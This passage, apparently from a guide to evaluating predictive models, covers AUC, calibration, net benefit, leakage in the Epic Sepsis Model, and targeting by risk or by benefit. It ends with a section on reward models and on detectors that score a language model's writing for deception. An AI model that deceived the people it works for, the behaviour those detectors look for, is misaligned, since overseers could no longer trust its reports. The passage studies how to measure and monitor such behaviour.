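Without any measurement of the intended outcome, an evaluator can rule out some bad targets but can't confirm a good one. In the artificial policing example, no test on the arrest data could establish whether the court should use neighbourhood. Adding proxies helps only if their errors differ, and someone has to judge whether they do.

A discriminant test rules out only the alternatives that the evaluator thought to name. A health-cost model could pass a test against race and still be predicting access to care. Simulations have a related limit. Guerdan and colleagues point out that the researcher must assume how the proxy differs from the intended outcome, and that a wrong assumption can lead to overconfident conclusions.

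Guerdan and colleagues also recommend *sensitivity analysis*, which means working out how large an error would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose 12% of defendants in one city and 8% in another are re-arrested, and a court concludes that the first group is more dangerous. The order reverses if police in the first city make more than 1.5 times as many arrests per offence as police in the second. Arrest rates for simple assault in Memphis and the Nashville area differed by more than that, so the court could not rely on its ranking. The analysis doesn't show which group offends more, but it shows that the court would need to compare arrests per offence in the two cities to find out.

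## How can an evaluator check that the target is predicted well enough?

A model predicts its target well enough if people who act on its predictions make better decisions than they would without it. The AUC can't show this, although some developers use a threshold such as 0.7 to decide whether a project goes ahead. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues argue that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because the AUC doesn't account for the harm from missed cases and false alarms. A low AUC doesn't prove that a model is useless either, since noise in the target lowers the AUC.

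The AUC also does not measure whether the predicted risks are the right size. If a hospital divided every risk from a cancer model by 100, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUC would not change. But a woman with an 80% risk of cancer would get a predicted risk of 0.8%, and her surgeon might choose too small an operation.

### Errors at the decision threshold

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate their advice with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between extensive and conservative surgery, and guidelines often recommend extensive surgery when the risk is 10% or more. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. At the 10% threshold, it flagged 578 women, 414 of whom had cancer, and missed 20 cancers, for a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 72%.

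The threshold should depend on the consequences of the decision. A surgeon who performs extensive surgery when the risk of cancer is 10% or higher accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a woman with cancer. Clinicians consulted in several countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. Analysts often pick the threshold that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity instead, but that treats the two as equally important, which they rarely are in medicine.

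### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have it. An evaluator can check this at four levels, from the least to the most demanding:

1. *The average.* The predicted risks should add up to the number of cases. ADNEX's risks added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 women had cancer, which is 23% more.
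2. *The spread.* An overconfident model gives risks that are too close to 0 and 1. The *calibration slope* measures this, and a slope below 1 means too much spread. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, which is about right.
3. *The whole range.* A calibration plot compares predicted risks with observed frequencies at every level. ADNEX underestimated the risk at almost all of them.
4. *Every combination of features.* No real model achieves this, but an evaluator can draw separate plots for groups such as women before and after menopause.

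Developers can often correct the first two faults by *recalibrating* the model, which means fitting a curve that converts its old risks into new ones. When Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX, the predicted risks became more accurate and the AUC stayed the same, but overall accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got worse. Recalibration had raised the risks, so the model caught more cancers but flagged more benign tumours. A team that compared the two versions by accuracy would have kept the worse one, because accuracy counts the two errors equally, whereas a surgeon who chose the 10% threshold considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

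Calibration matters less when the number of places is fixed. A university office that offers therapy to the highest-scoring tenth of students will choose the same students even if the scores are poorly calibrated, as long as the ranking doesn't change.

### Net benefit

*Net benefit* combines the two kinds of error into one figure. If p is the threshold risk, the lowest risk at which the decision-maker would want to act, then

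net benefit = (true positives / people) − (false positives / people) × p/(1 − p)

The factor p/(1 − p) is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of one true positive. Someone willing to act at a risk of 2% would accept 49 false alarms for each true positive, so the factor is 1/49.

In the earlier suicide example, the model produced 40 true positives and 995 false positives among 10,000 patients, 50 of whom were cases. At p = 2%, the net benefit is 0.0040 − 0.0995 × 0.0204, or +0.0020.

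| Threshold risk p | Act on the model's flags | Act on no one | Act on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.0020 | 0 | −0.015 |
| 5% | −0.0012 | 0 | −0.047 |

A hospital might be willing to make a follow-up phone call to any patient whose risk is at least 2%. Calling everyone the model flags would then be worth as much as finding 20 of the 50 cases with no false alarms, even though 96% of the flags are wrong. A longer hospital stay burdens the patient more than a call. If the hospital would extend a stay only for a risk of at least 5%, keeping every flagged patient longer would be worse than doing nothing.

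The net benefit switches from positive to negative at p = 3.9%, the positive predictive value. The hospital would do better to call everyone if p is below 0.11%, the risk among the patients the model didn't flag. These figures assume that the model flags the same people throughout. If its predicted risks are well calibrated, the hospital can instead flag only patients above 5% for the costlier measure and recalculate the net benefit.

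A plot of net benefit against p is a *decision curve*. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) advises using the model or test with the highest net benefit across a range of preferences. A high AUC doesn't guarantee a large gain in net benefit. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for extensive surgery on every woman. Nearly half the women had cancer, so surgeons willing to operate at a risk of 10% would do almost as well without the model.

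A model also has to do better than current practice. If the psychiatric hospital's staff already identify 30 of the 50 patients and raise 300 false alarms, their net benefit at p = 2% is 0.0024. Replacing their judgement with the model would then slightly reduce net benefit. Evaluators should also compare the model with a simple rule, since the winners of the Fragile Families Challenge barely outperformed a regression on four variables.

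### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used models in American hospitals, did badly on several of these checks. It gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it throughout the stay. Epic Systems, a supplier of health-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

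*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had supplied none of the training data. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63. With alerts set to a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

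The researchers also compared the model with current practice and found that it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one whose treatment the model might have sped up.

Epic and the Michigan team had measured different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic's target was sepsis that hospitals had billed for, and that Epic dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of federal agencies and left out scores from after clinicians had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's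 analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The gap between 0.83 and 0.63 is therefore partly due to differences in the relevance of the targets.

Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better. But raising the threshold can only increase the share of missed cases. EHRIntelligence reported on another evaluation, in which the model, at thresholds of 8 to 10, missed more cases and gave later warnings than two simple bedside scores. At those thresholds, clinicians had typically acted on a suspected infection 1 to 2.5 hours before the alert.

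The Epic sepsis model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison in which the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

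### When the features contain the answer

*Leakage* occurs when a model's features include information that will not exist, or will no longer be useful, at the time of the decision. Epic's model included antibiotics as a feature, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them would raise the patient's score, and the model could "predict" what the doctor already suspected.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came after treatment began. The study calculated the results three times, each time with an earlier cut-off, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis.

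| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order that suggested treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of stays with sepsis, clinicians ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. Before any of these orders, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so picking patients at random would have worked as well.

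Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop in the commercial model's AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting earlier is harder and leaves less data to work with. A typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record when clinicians placed the first relevant one, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple regression model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUC dropped from 0.60 to 0.51. If that drop of 0.09 reflects the harder task, it accounts for more than half of the commercial model's drop of 0.15. The regression model did nearly as well as the commercial model before onset, and slightly better before treatment.

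Epic responded that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). In one hospital study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after staff began to receive the alerts. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that study open to serious bias. Its sepsis cases were identified from billing codes, and staff who were watching for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment hadn't improved.

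An ordinary held-out test can't reveal leakage, because the test rows contain the same leaked information as the training rows. Suppose the university office predicts which students will seek counselling, and one feature records deadline extensions that a counsellor recommended. That feature would predict counselling extremely well, but only for students the counsellors already knew. To catch this, an evaluator can list when each feature enters the record, remove everything that arrives after the decision, and test the model again. If performance drops sharply, the earlier result was a poor estimate of how well the model would work in use.

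### Newer versions and new hospitals

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Its target is Sepsis-3, which combines organ dysfunction with a suspected infection. Three evaluations of it appeared in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated it at four health systems already using it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Dutta and colleagues ran it in the background at nine hospitals in and around Massachusetts, without showing the scores to clinicians. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues did the same at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

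| Evaluation | Encounters | AUC per patient stay | Positive predictive value at a sensitivity of about 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The new version predicts better than the old one, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 in the same four health systems. It also depends less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in the AUC for Sepsis-3 when they cut off the data before antibiotics or blood cultures, but the AUC fell to 0.75 when they did so before the first lactate test, so some dependence may remain.

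An AUC near 0.9 overstates how well the model would work on a ward. About two-thirds of the encounters in Dutta and colleagues' study were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Decision curves showed a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms do little harm.

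Tuttle and colleagues found that the model's measured accuracy also depends on which scores an evaluation counts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and most evaluations keep only the highest score from each stay. For patients with sepsis, they first took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which discards any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis mostly left within hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm. When the researchers instead checked every score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts rose from about 6 to 24 for each correct one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, reduced the AUC to 0.53, because early false alarms blocked later warnings.

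The other two teams also scored individual predictions and got much higher AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over the next 12 hours and 0.84 over the next eight. Their hospitals had retrained the model on local patients, while Tuttle and colleagues tested the general version. The teams also used different calculation methods, so the 0.62 figure may not apply elsewhere.

A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's results or copy its threshold. To reach a sensitivity of 60%, the four health systems needed thresholds from 14 to 37. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that testing a model at a new site requires at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. At a sepsis rate of 3%, a hospital would need about 3,300 to 6,700 stays to reach that minimum.

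The evaluator should repeat the test at later dates because patients and treatments change, and because the model can change the data. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count towards the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert can look correct because of the orders it prompted. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after hospitals switched to the new version, which suggests that the effect was small, but these hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

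### What current guidance asks for

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the outcome. They warn against using 15 of the measures, including accuracy and F1. None of the 32 measures tests whether the right outcome was chosen.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used guideline with a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. The checklist includes defining the outcome and explaining why it was chosen. Since it covers only whether the reporting is complete, a team can satisfy it even if their reason for choosing the outcome is poor.

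*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging such studies, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the tool, explains that assessors check whether the features would be available at the time of use, how and when researchers measured the outcome, and whether there could have been data leakage. Asking these questions would have exposed several of the sepsis model's problems.

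Assessors also judge whether the outcome suits the intended use, which comes closest to a test of relevance. But they must first decide what the intended use is. An assessor looking for a model of future medical spending could reasonably approve the outcome in Obermeyer and colleagues' health-cost model. One looking for a model of patients' need for care should reject it, but would have to know that cost and need differ to do so.

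### How a model with the wrong target passes

Suppose the university office has 10,000 students, of whom 1,000 need therapy and 2,000 often buy groceries online. By mistake, it uses a model that predicts online shopping, and neither the shopping nor the model's score is related to needing therapy. The model flags 2,000 students, 1,400 of whom shop online. The office would offer therapy to students with at least a 20% risk of needing it, so a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a true positive.

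| Check | Against online shopping | Against need for therapy |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | About 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Flags that are correct | 70% | 10% |
| Net benefit at p = 20% | +0.125 | −0.025 |

An evaluator with only the shopping data sees the middle column. Offering therapy to the students the model flags would be worse than offering it to nobody, by the office's own weighing of costs. This would be true even if the model were also perfectly calibrated, beat a simple rule based on age, used no leaked features and worked equally well at another university the following year.

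Different definitions of sepsis are easy to confuse, but a model's AUC can depend on which one is used. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three established definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The number of encounters with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. The highest AUC was for the definition used in hospital quality reporting, although the model had been trained to predict a different one. That higher AUC is not evidence that the definition is the most useful at the bedside.

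Sepsis-3 may also set the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A warning 3 hours before that onset would count as early when the model is tested, but it would come 4 hours after these clinicians would have started treatment.

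The definition also requires cultures and antibiotics, so Wong, Currey and colleagues could count patients as septic only if doctors eventually treated them. If the model had flagged a patient whose sepsis every doctor missed, the alert would have counted as a false alarm.

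## Is a relevant target, predicted well, enough?

A model can predict a relevant outcome accurately and still be a poor guide to action. Decision-makers usually want to know what would happen to a person under a particular decision, but their data record what happened under earlier decisions. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this gap *target specification bias*.

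In 1995, Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was helping to build models to advise doctors which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat as outpatients. The models' target was death, which a neural network predicted well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another algorithm, trained on the same records, produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors suggested this was because they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment reduced the number of deaths.

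Suppose that with ordinary care 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die, compared with 10% of other patients, and that intensive care cuts the death rate of those with asthma to 5%. The recorded death rates are then 5% and 10%, and a model that learns these rates is accurate for past patients. If a hospital used it to send low-risk patients home, it would send home the patients with asthma, and their death rate could rise to 20% or more.

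The deaths had been counted correctly, and a held-out test would have confirmed the model's accuracy. Tal points out that more data from the same hospital wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because its doctors would have treated the new asthma patients the same way.

### A third failure or a form of the first?

On one reading, the pneumonia model had a target of low relevance. The doctors' intended outcome, Y*, was whether a patient would die with ordinary care. The recorded deaths had label bias because of what Guerdan and colleagues call intervention effects. The target also fails the oracle test, since a model that predicted every recorded death perfectly would still rate patients with asthma as safe.

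Tal prefers to treat the problem as distinct from using a bad proxy. A health system that predicts cost can switch to predicting illness, a different kind of quantity that is also in its records. In the pneumonia case, the target and the intended outcome are both deaths, and the records don't show what would have happened to the same patients with different care. Tal compares this with measuring time. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from all outside influence, which no laboratory can produce. Physicists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal and correct for the difference. Similarly, a hospital would have to state which care it wants to hold equal, then estimate how the recorded deaths differ from deaths under that care.

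The first reading is enough to identify the pneumonia model's fault, but Tal's reading explains why that fault is hard to repair. Let Y(0) be whether a patient would die without a treatment, and Y(1) whether the patient would die with it. A hospital could measure Y(0) in a true-outcome sample by withholding the treatment from randomly chosen patients, although this would be unethical for patients with severe asthma. The patient's *benefit* is Y(0) − Y(1), and no sample can reveal it for any individual, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. A randomised trial can show only the average benefit among groups of similar patients.

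Even perfect knowledge of Y(0) would therefore tell a decision-maker who is at risk, but not whom the treatment would help.

### Highest risk and greatest benefit

Risk is a good guide to benefit if help reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. A drug that cuts the risk of a stroke by a quarter takes 10 percentage points off a risk of 40% but only 1 point off a risk of 4%. Other kinds of help work differently. Suppose a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of sending in a form by 1.5:

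| Chance of sending the form without a reminder | Chance with a reminder | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3% | 2.3 points |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 points |

The people least likely to send the form benefit least, because a weak nudge is not enough for them.

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found a similar pattern in trials at the City University of New York. The university texted and emailed randomly chosen students to remind them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. In the 2017 trial of 25,167 students, the reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%.

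The researchers then used the trial data to estimate what would have happened if the university had sent reminders to only half the students. One way to choose that half was with a *causal forest*, an algorithm that repeatedly splits people into groups whose average benefits differ as much as possible, then combines the results of thousands of such splits.

| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the full gain in applications |
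|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the highest benefit according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Those with the highest benefit according to a simpler model | 75% |

Targeting by risk did worse than a lottery, although the model's predictions of who would apply were good enough to be useful. The simpler model used the same predictions and assumed, like the table of odds, that a reminder had the same effect on everyone's odds, so it gave priority to students with a moderate chance of applying. Some of the students at highest risk of missing the deadline had probably dropped out of college, and reminders had less effect on students who were no longer enrolled. Because the deadline wasn't binding, the trial doesn't show how many students each method would have kept from losing their aid.

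Liu and colleagues describe a comparable result from an American programme that made some people on unemployment benefits attend job services. The programme used a model to select those likely to claim for longest. The model predicted the length of claims better than earlier models in other states, but the predicted length was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports a larger difference in medicine. The SPRINT trial had found that intensive blood pressure treatment reduced cardiovascular disease by 25% compared with standard treatment. Inoue and colleagues reanalysed the trial with a causal forest to estimate how much each person would benefit. Treating people whose systolic blood pressure was at least 130 mm Hg lowered their risk by an average of 1.65 percentage points, while treating people with an estimated benefit above zero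 lowered theirs by 9.36 points.

The two rules may select different numbers of people, so the comparison did not test how to fill a fixed number of places. The 9.36 figure also implies that patients differ greatly in how they respond. If the treatment cut everyone's risk by a quarter, a person would need a starting risk of about 37% to gain that much. Causal forests can exaggerate such differences. In the financial-aid trials, the actual differences in benefit were about 55% to 79% as large as the algorithm estimated.

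*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used data from five trials to compare targeting by risk, targeting by estimated benefit, and a lottery. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, acupuncture for headaches, a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, and small classes in Tennessee kindergartens. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain. Targeting by risk tended to do better than a lottery, but in every trial the difference could have been due to chance. Targeting by estimated benefit clearly beat targeting by risk only for small classes.

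Sharma and Wilder also simulated much better estimates of benefit by letting the ranking use people's actual results. Targeting by benefit then did better than targeting by risk in all five trials. It still did better when they biased the data by systematically removing up to a quarter of the cases. At that level of bias, a policymaker would have to value a gain for someone at the 75th percentile of risk nearly six times as much as the same gain for someone at the 25th before preferring to target by risk. But the ranking and the evaluation used the same people's results, so someone who happened to do well could count as having benefited. The simulation is best read as an optimistic limit on what better data could achieve.

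### A dropout warning system in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System does reasonably well on both target choice and prediction. Since 2012, it has predicted whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 will graduate from high school on time, which is close to what the schools want to know. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The AUC was 0.80. About 97% of the pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk.

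The scores were less reliable for comparing pupils of different races. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, the predicted chance was about 35% for White pupils and about 60% for other pupils. A school that worked down the list would have reached the White pupils first.

To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The system labels pupils high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 percentage points, is below 78.5%. Pupils just above and just below this cut-off are almost identical except for the label, so a sudden jump in graduation rates there would be an effect of the label.

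| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

The labels may have helped, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The estimates apply only to pupils near the cut-offs, so the effect on those at the highest risk could differ. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance or resources to turn a warning into effective help.

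They also asked whether the state needed predictions about individuals. They trained one model on every available feature and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. Of the 11% of pupils the full model rated at highest risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% the school-level model rated at highest risk. If help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping either group produces five extra graduates per 100 pupils.

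That argument assumes that both groups would respond equally well. The school-level group had better attendance and test scores, so it might respond better, but nobody has tested this. The school-level model also misses struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10% of all pupils fell outside its high-risk group, although the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. But identifying schools points to remedies that a list of pupils doesn't, such as smaller classes. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the school-level approach was a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

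Despite Wisconsin's results, other warning systems may work. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the predictions and the advice together.

### When more places are worth more than a better model

An organisation can spend money on improving its model or on helping more people. In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Perdomo (2023) derives conditions under which helping more people does more good than improving predictions.

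The earlier formula for limited places can illustrate the choice. Suppose a university has 1,000 students and 100 therapy places. The benefit of therapy has a standard deviation of 2 points on a wellbeing scale across students, and the model's score has a correlation of 0.5 with benefit. The average benefit among the students served is the average for all students plus 0.5 × 1.755 × 2 points. The table gives the total benefit for everyone served.

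| Option | Total benefit if therapy helps the average student by 4 points | Total benefit if it helps by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 places, correlation of 0.5 | 576 | 276 |
| 100 places, correlation of 0.6 | 611 | 311 |
| 110 places, correlation of 0.5 | 628 | 298 |

Ten more therapy places do more good than the better model if therapy helps most students a good deal, but finding the right students matters more if it helps the average student only a little. The university would also have to compare costs, since ten places might cost far more than a few months of a data scientist's time.

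*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) studies the same trade-off for programmes that aim to reach the people in greatest need. Its mathematical analysis and real-world case study both show that improving predictions isn't always a better investment than screening more people.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Perdomo and colleagues call a high-risk label that works a "self-negating prophecy", because the school's response should stop the prediction from coming true. Suppose a school flags 100 pupils, 40 of whom would drop out without help. The school helps all 100, and only 10 drop out. An evaluator who compares the flags with the new records will find that 10% were correct instead of 40%, although the system has kept 30 pupils in school. If the developers then retrain the model on these records, it will rate such pupils as low risk, and the school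 may stop helping them. The pneumonia model underestimated the risk to patients with asthma in the same way.

A prediction can also make itself come true. Tal quotes the researchers Jessica Paulus and David Kent on models of medical futility, which predict whether further treatment can save a patient. They argue that such a model should predict death under ideal care, but the records show death under the care patients received.

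Suppose a model predicts a high risk of death for 100 patients and a lower risk for another 100, but with treatment 60 in each group would die. The model's AUC is only 0.5. Doctors trust it and withhold treatment from the high-risk group, in which 95 patients now die. The 35 extra deaths caused by using the model raise its AUC to 0.75 in the new records.

To detect either effect, an evaluator needs to know what people did in response to each prediction and to compare those cases with similar ones in which people acted differently. In Wisconsin, the cut-off between labels made that comparison possible.

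### Why programmes still target by risk

Targeting by benefit requires information that most organisations don't have. A school can estimate the risk of dropping out from records that predate its tutoring programme. But it has to compare tutored and untutored pupils who are otherwise alike, ideally in a randomised trial, to estimate who benefits from tutoring. In the abstract of a talk, Wilder calls risk "at best a noisy proxy" for benefit in the programmes he studied, but adds that large trials are rare in practice.

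Such trials have to be large because differences in benefit are harder to measure than the average benefit. In the 2017 financial-aid trial, the standard error of the average benefit was 0.6 percentage points. Comparing the benefit in two halves of the sample doubles the standard error to 1.2 points, because each half has fewer students and the comparison combines the errors of both estimates. That was precise enough for Athey and colleagues to detect differences of three to five points between students with high and low estimated benefits. With 2,500 students, the standard error would have been about 3.8 points, and they could easily have missed these differences.

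Organisations can also have good reasons to give priority to people at high risk. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, note that many people consider it worthwhile in itself to help those in greatest need, even if others would benefit more. An organisation that holds this view wants to predict people's risk without help, so an accurate prediction of that risk serves its purpose. Wilder and Welle also cite research in which people at high risk had more room to improve.

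Predicting risk is also enough when the help works reliably for everyone who needs it. Liu and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A weather forecast is all the person needs, because umbrellas are known to work and carrying one doesn't affect the rain. Similarly, a programme in Los Angeles uses predictions to offer cash to people at risk of homelessness. If the cash prevents homelessness in nearly every case, the agency only has to find the people who would otherwise lose their homes.

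An agency that is unsure whether its help works this way can learn while still serving people at high risk. Wilder proposes giving most places to those in greatest need and assigning some at random, so that the agency can compare similar people with and without help. Using data on human services in Pittsburgh, he reports that an agency could learn about benefits almost as fast as possible while reaching people in need only modestly less well.

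## Do reward models and deception detectors fail in the same two ways?

Reward models and deception detectors can both fail by learning an irrelevant target or by predicting a relevant one badly. A *reward model* scores an answer to a question. It learns from pairs of answers in which people, or sometimes another AI model, picked the one they preferred. The proxy target is that choice, and the intended outcome is which answer is better. A *deception detector* scores a language model's writing for signs of deception. Its proxy target is often whether someone instructed the model to lie, and the intended outcome is whether the model is deceiving anyone.

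Most reward models turn the difference between two scores, r₁ and r₂, into a probability:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A reward model's *accuracy* is the share of test comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer labelled as better.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

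Developers use reward models in two main ways. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how well it works in each use.

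Their benchmark has 1,865 questions, most with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores about 25%. The labels mostly depend on whether an answer is correct, safe or on topic, rather than on which answer people liked. It therefore tests models trained on preferences against something closer to quality.

A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark was a good guide to how well it worked in best-of-N sampling. The researchers had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in seven existing tests of skills including mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

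The benchmark score was a much poorer guide for reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, roughly 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which had a different base model from the language model being trained, often failed to improve it. Results also dropped when a reward model had learned from a different set of prompts.

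A likely reason, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that a benchmark contains answers from many models, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only the current language model's answers. This would be a failure of performance, like that of a sepsis model at a new hospital. To check for it, a team can collect new answers from the language model in training, ask people to compare them, and recalculate the reward model's accuracy on them.

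Even a reward model's accuracy on suitable prompts may predict little about how much it improves a language model. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. An irrelevant target can't explain this, because they used another reward model as the "truth" both to measure accuracy and to mark the final answers. That truth is only a simulation, but they found similar trends when a GPT model judged the answers instead.

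Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some errors hardly affect training and others help it. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, the push towards an answer is its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the push towards the best answer is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the push towards the mediocre one is 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284. Training therefore moves towards the mediocre answer first and can stay there for a long time. If a reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the push towards it would be slightly negative, and the best answer would become more likely from the start.

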